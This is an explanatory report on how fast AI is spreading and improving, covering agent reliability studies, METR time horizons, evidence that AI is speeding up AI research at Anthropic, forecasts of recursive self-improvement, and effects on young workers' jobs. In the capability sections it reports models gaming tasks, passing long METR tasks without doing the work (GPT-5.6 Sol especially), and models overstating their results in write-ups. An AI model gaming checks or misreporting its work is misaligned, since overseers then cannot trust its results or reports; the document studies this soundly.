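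The argument about competition is plausible, but it depends on people staying better than AI at the harder decisions. The argument about responsibility depends partly on a political choice that may go the other way. Technology could also reduce some of the checking. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification, as a way to check code written by AI. A person would still have to decide on the specification.

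### Accurate but unreliable

Checking takes so much time partly because AI agents are unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right.

Two agents can both score 70% on a standard benchmark but fail in different ways. One might succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other might have a 30% chance of failing at any task on any attempt, so it would get the same task right five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

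Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics to measure them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and differently worded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and whether it can tell its successes from its failures.
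- Safety is whether it keeps to the rules it was given, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

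Consistency is scored differently from accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the study's results, uses the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because a user would at least know what to expect.

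The tracker's averages over both benchmarks show a much wider spread in accuracy than in reliability.

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Safety (not part of overall reliability) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

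These figures compare agents with one another, not over time. According to Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology keynote, reliability rose only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy "shot up dramatically". Most of the improvement was in customer service. On the open-ended tasks, reliability barely changed, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% have the same reliability score, 0.82.

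The headline comparison is a little unfair to the newer models. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and even weak models scored close to the maximum on robustness, so a third of the score had almost no room to rise. Predictability differs widely between agents. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, so accuracy and reliability tend to go together.

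Consistency is the more worrying result, with the least accurate agent scoring 0.72 and the most accurate only 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents usually cope well when a tool breaks but can fail when someone rewords a request. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they are no better at telling which answers are wrong. A company would need that ability to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

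How much unreliability slows adoption depends on the use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant, because someone checks its work. This helps explain why coding assistants spread so quickly. The same agent might be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tests. *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's announcement of the preprint, tentatively suggests that poor reliability helps explain why the economic effects of agents have been gradual.

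That explanation fits the results, but the study didn't measure what companies do. It also covered only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included. One objection is that AI will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are far from this on realistic tasks and that benchmarks will keep getting harder.

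### Does software need decades?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

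A hospital can therefore have official systems that are decades old while its doctors consult a chatbot that nobody there approved. This is a strong objection to the claim that safety concerns will keep AI out of high-stakes work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that organisations will adapt slowly, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still works in a hospital organised as it was before.

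Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The researchers who ran the survey estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour in which people used AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

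Those hours are from 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure. When people mostly chatted with AI, the time they spent on it roughly showed how much work it did. But if someone gives an agent two minutes of instructions and it works alone for an afternoon, that work would barely add to the hours of use.

More recent figures for firms still suggest shallow use. The British adoption figures for 2026 would mean that fewer than one worker in twelve used AI, if the adopting firms were of average size. The true share could be higher if large firms use AI more, or if employees use it without telling anyone. In a November 2026 talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a scholar of technology studies called the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". In this pattern, people hear about a tool, watch early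 adopters, try it and keep it if it helps. This is an informed judgement, and the talk didn't measure how fast people are adopting AI.

Revenue is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss. The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it, and says this was already growing unusually fast by historical standards in 2025. One complaint in *AI is Not Normal Technology* is that surveys of adults tend to miss heavy business users, but revenue includes their spending.

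Rapid revenue growth is good evidence that the second and third stages of the model, applications and early adoption, can go quickly. It is weaker evidence about the fourth stage, because a company can spend heavily on AI while still working out what to do with it, just as factory owners paid for electrical equipment long before they got much out of it. This argument becomes less convincing if the spending continues for years, because firms don't usually keep paying more for something that doesn't help them.

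### Could any evidence count against the model?

A theory that allows for both quick adoption and slow adaptation could fit any outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they themselves call it a very weak claim. They also say that neither a new AI breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about it. They defend it as a causal framework that contrasts with the expectation of superintelligence, and they think people can share the framework without agreeing on any specific effect.

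Narayanan and Kapoor make some claims that could turn out false, though it is hard to imagine evidence against their claim that technology affects society through the people who use it. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. They also expect adaptation to take decades. That estimate would be wrong if several large industries reorganised around AI within five years and became far more productive, even if every step had gone through the four stages in order.

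*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that the slowness of institutions tells us very little about AI. A change could take 30 years and still be unlike any before it. This is right, and it limits what the model can show. Slow diffusion would give people time to adapt, but they might still dislike the result.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI might also shorten the later stages. For example, it can write the code that connects it to a company's old systems, or interview employees and write down what they know. Developers are already working on this integration, though largely through human staff. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work.

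AI can help a great deal when change is held up by work that someone could do at a computer, but much less when it is held up by a regulator's permission, a clinical trial or a dispute over who will lose their budget. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, and that officials already use AI. But the first point assumes a level of AI that might not be available in the later stages for some time, and officials who use AI to write memos faster don't necessarily reach agreement any sooner.

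The limits on adoption are weakest inside the AI companies, which face little regulation, employ experts in the technology, and can use new models before anyone else. The *AI 2027* team therefore thinks slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters to its forecast, because the process it worries about needs only a few companies to use AI for their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a much better model would face the same obstacles outside those companies. Both views could be right for a while, with AI research speeding up in a few companies while most hospitals, courts and factories work much as they did before.

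## Has AI progress been gradual so far?

AI's measured capability has risen very fast since 2023, mostly without large jumps. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside evidence yet that AI is speeding up its own development, though only at one company. If that evidence holds up, the smooth progress so far is a poor guide to the next two years.

### A steep curve

The British scenarios cite time horizons of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. METR reported 40 hours in November, which implies a doubling time of about five months since February. The apparent slowdown mostly reflects the choice of starting point. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of its rivals, and METR's 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 61 hours. Starting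 from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025 gives a doubling time of about four months.

A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than one based on any two. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded results. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

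AI can do much less when the user needs it to be reliable. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed four times in five.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
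| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's 50% horizon but lengthened the 80% horizon by less than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a longer 80% horizon than Opus 4.6 but a much shorter 50% horizon. Over longer periods the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the tasks that models can do reliably have also been getting longer, though they started out much shorter.

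Time horizons are hardest to measure for the most capable models. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's older set take people 16 hours or more. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the AI had found a way to pass without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR rejected both horizon estimates. A real jump in capability in mid-2026 could therefore have gone unmeasured.

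Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The leading models have similar overall scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra has the record in mathematics, at 170, but Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164.

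Scores have risen much more abruptly on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pass rates like these can rise suddenly while the underlying ability improves smoothly, because many projects are about equally hard and come within reach together. A freelancer's client would still experience a jump, although the best agent failed on most of the projects.

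### New mathematics

AI solved several famous open problems in the autumn of 2026. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That month the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider, its research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. The method doesn't rely on chance, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. The three researchers wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and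 clarify them.

These results came much sooner than many people expected. In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* said both camps expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". If a new theorem counts as science and a person may choose the problem, AI did this more than two years before that date. On a stricter reading, AI would also have to decide which questions are worth asking and answer them by experiment, so the forecast might still come true.

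In a July 2026 keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to the moments of insight in which scientists connect apparently unrelated fields, though there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas. He suggested that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which current AI can't do, but he stressed that this was a hypothesis. He expected AI to keep improving fastest at tasks where someone can check the answer.

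The autumn results fit the second claim better than the first. Proofs are among the most verifiable kinds of intellectual work, so by Narayanan's distinction AI should do well at them. But he also called creativity the "epitome" of an unverifiable task. That now looks too simple, because people can check a proof without measuring the creativity that went into it. If AI can find new ideas wherever their results are easy to check, it can do so in a good deal of science and engineering.

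AI is still weak at judgement. In November tests of work close to AI research, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

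A break from gradual progress is most likely to begin in AI research itself. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is unreliable, but the increase is very large.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast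 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

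With models from every developer included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A third possibility is that Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at a doubling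 of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose the rate of progress doubles. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now supply 1.5 times the old total, which is three times their former contribution. If they used to supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this factor to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

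Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments. In the standard economic model that Cotra uses, if labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery by adding only labour takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, easy discoveries run out. The faster researchers use them up, the more work the next one takes, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra roughly estimates that the speed-up required by now is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

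Cotra notes that this agrees with informal reports by Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. These reports are weak support, however. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

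The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for only a third of research output and experiments for the rest, the speed-up would require 8 to 27 times as much labour, before allowing for harder discoveries. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour would double the pace, and METR's result would need another explanation. Anyone who doubts that AI could have made researchers ten times faster therefore has some reason to doubt that the pace doubled.

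A small experiment measured something narrower more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain for models four months apart. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, with success measured by how fast the program ran. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

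### Evidence that people still hold the pace

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Yet at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a great deal changed in a few weeks or the October measures missed something.

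AI has also done badly when tested on AI research problems that people had already solved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of what AI can invent.

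Narayanan's keynote describes another way to run such a test. Researchers give an AI agent a few thousand dollars and a problem that a human team has solved but not yet published. That team judges the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the judges have thought about the problem for months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

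Two questions are very few, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out after both studies. But METR's reviews of two Claude models support the same conclusion. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged its progress to be roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to show the model's limits. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. In November METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

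The most direct argument against rapid acceleration comes from the companies' records of everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam uses the extrapolated figure for the same model, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

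Part of this gap comes from the measurements. METR says the people it times know less about a task than an employee would, so they take longer and the AI's horizon comes out longer too. METR's tests also use a program to score the work, and AI does much worse when people judge its work as a whole. Naam considers other objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But differences in measurement don't easily explain slow growth, which is the more important part of the argument.

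OpenAI's own account is more optimistic than these numbers. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than one time in five on much shorter ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in measures such as the amount of code its researchers write. Its November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled "The jagged frontier", a reference to AI's uneven abilities.

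METR's and Naam's findings can both be right, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam's figures describe many kinds of work at two other companies. The main disagreement is over whether fast progress on checkable tasks is enough to speed up research as a whole. Most AI research may consist of changes that somebody can test by training a model and checking its score. In that case, poor judgement might not hold AI back for long. If choosing what to test is the hard part, progress could stay close to its present pace even after AI does nearly all the engineering.

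### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

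Forecasts of the time horizon were closer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026. That was the middle of a range, with a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. METR's November figure is right at the upper end of this range, so the guess was too low, but not surprisingly so. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime.

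*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

The same team now thinks AI is speeding up research earlier than its scenario predicted. If METR is right about the doubling and about AI's share in it, AI alone is making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues say is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Oddly, AI is more useful to researchers than the scenario predicted even though it is less capable. AI may need less skill to speed up research than the team assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

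Few people who follow AI progress closely expected METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also points out that, looking only at public models, one can argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models.

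An apparent acceleration in revenue can be misleading. Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

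### How likely forecasters think each path is

In August 2026 appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook for decision-makers, gave probabilities for the following 36 months:

| Path | Probability | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | Marginal gains, with most change coming from wider use of existing AI |
| Continued pace | 50% | Steady gains, with AI doing most routine coding and testing |
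| Accelerated pace | 45% | Gains that build on each other as AI contributes to AI research, with possible jumps |

The institute considers steady progress the most likely path by a small margin. This "continued pace" means three more years at roughly the recent rate, which would take AI far beyond the slow British scenarios. The institute gives a truly slow path only a 5% chance. It made these estimates before METR's assessment, which suggests that AI already contributes to AI research in the way the third path describes. The estimates are one organisation's judgements and aren't derived from a model.

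The AI Futures Project is much more confident of a break. All the contributors to its November update expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They are less certain that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, giving this a 35% to 65% chance.

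The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028, and two co-authors' median was 2031. By November 2025, the three medians had moved back to 2030, 2033 and 2035. The team's forecasts then moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update changed little, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, everyone on the team expected one in 2027.

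This forecast changed mainly because of a single report, METR's assessment. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all drew dramatic conclusions from it, so their agreement adds little further evidence. If METR has misread the evidence that Anthropic redacted, all three are wrong too.

### What would show a break

METR's doubling does not by itself show that gradual progress is over. If progress is twice as fast but steady, institutions have half as much time to respond, but a quick regulator might still cope. Under recursive self-improvement, progress would keep accelerating as each model helps build a better one. Researchers could detect this by repeating several measures from 2026.

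| Measure | In 2026 | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress compared with the earlier trend | About 2 times at Anthropic, 1.4 times across all developers | Both figures keep rising |
| AI's results on unpublished research questions | The original researchers rejected both | Researchers accept most of them |
| Length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google | About 9 to 12 minutes | Several hours or more |
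| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August | More than half by mid-2027 |

The last sign comes from an extrapolation by Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, that also projects Anthropic's research will be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. If the share levels off instead, or rises without any change in the pace of progress, the case for a break becomes much weaker. A pace that stays at about twice the old rate would be harder to interpret. Cotra argues that discoveries get harder, so AI's help would have to keep growing just to sustain that pace.

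If, by the end of 2027, no company has deliberately slowed down and the leading ones still need their human researchers, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the most important claim in its update.

Outsiders can run only one of these tests themselves, the one that uses unpublished research questions. For the others, they need companies' internal data on models that may not be public yet. A government that watches only released products could keep seeing gradual progress for some months after the pace inside a company has changed.

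## Where do the effects on jobs concentrate?

In the United States, the clearest changes so far are among people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Since late 2022, employers have hired fewer of these young workers but have not laid off more of them. Total employment has kept growing, and economists disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI.

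### How the same tool can cut or create jobs

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version. AI can take over some of the tasks, which reduces the need for workers. It can also raise productivity, so that products get cheaper, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks AI can't do. And it can create new tasks, such as checking AI's output or fitting AI into a company's other systems.

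An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. It measures how much of the work could change, not whether the number of jobs will rise or fall.

Suppose AI raises output per worker by a factor of 1.4 overall, as in the earlier example of a software project where AI speeds up only the building. If competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, prices fall by about 29%. The change in sales depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of e, sales grow by a factor of 1.4^e. Because each worker produces 1.4 times as much, employment changes by a factor of 1.4^(e − 1).

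| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −29% |
| 0.5 | +18% | −15% |
| 1 | +40% | none |
| 1.5 | +66% | +18% |

Cash machines are the usual example of a technology that created the jobs people expected it to destroy. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and each new branch needed tellers. This growth lasted only as long as customers wanted more branches. The number of American tellers has fallen since people began to bank on their phones.

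Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit. If prices in the last row fell by only 15%, sales would rise by 28% and employment would fall by 9%. A tool that creates jobs in a competitive market could therefore destroy them in a market with few competitors.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

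Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Over the full period, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

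The decline came through reduced hiring. A firm with 100 junior staff that loses 25 a year to promotions and departures has to hire 25 to keep the number steady. If it hires only 15, it has 90 juniors after a year without laying anyone off. In the ADP data, young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave since 2022, which is the opposite of what mass layoffs would cause. Base pay has hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

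One explanation for the age pattern is that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates offer. Experienced staff also know things they learned on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where users mostly handed whole tasks to the AI, but employment was flat or rose, especially for older workers, in jobs where users mostly wanted help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

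The losses also vary by sex, type of occupation and region. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and young women's employment has fallen more steeply. In occupations that employ few graduates, the gap extends to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect people less there. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce.

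Some local declines are larger. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026), entry-level job ads in New York fell by about 37% between 2022 and 2024. But employers were hiring unusually fast in 2022 after the pandemic, so some of that fall would have happened even without AI.

The national pattern also has weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Since mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

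Education matters even more. Since November 2022, the most exposed fifth has lost 18 points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the figure to 9. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, 9 is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the knowledge people get from a degree, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is better.

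The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole. The table compares the sample with a national survey, the American Community Survey. Each figure is young people's employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus their growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Industries | ADP payrolls | National survey |
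|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources match closely for the industries where most people picture AI being used, but they differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing quickly. Some young people who would once have taken an office job at a bank may have found a similar one at a hospital. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for part of the difference.

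Government records also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses records that match workers to their employers, grouped by industry and state. In the fifth of these industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured as a share of employment, which had shrunk.

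### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer juniors?

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examined whether the firms that stopped hiring are the ones that use AI, which comparing occupations can't show. They used online résumés and job advertisements from about 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of firms had done so by March 2025, but they were large and had about 16% of the jobs.

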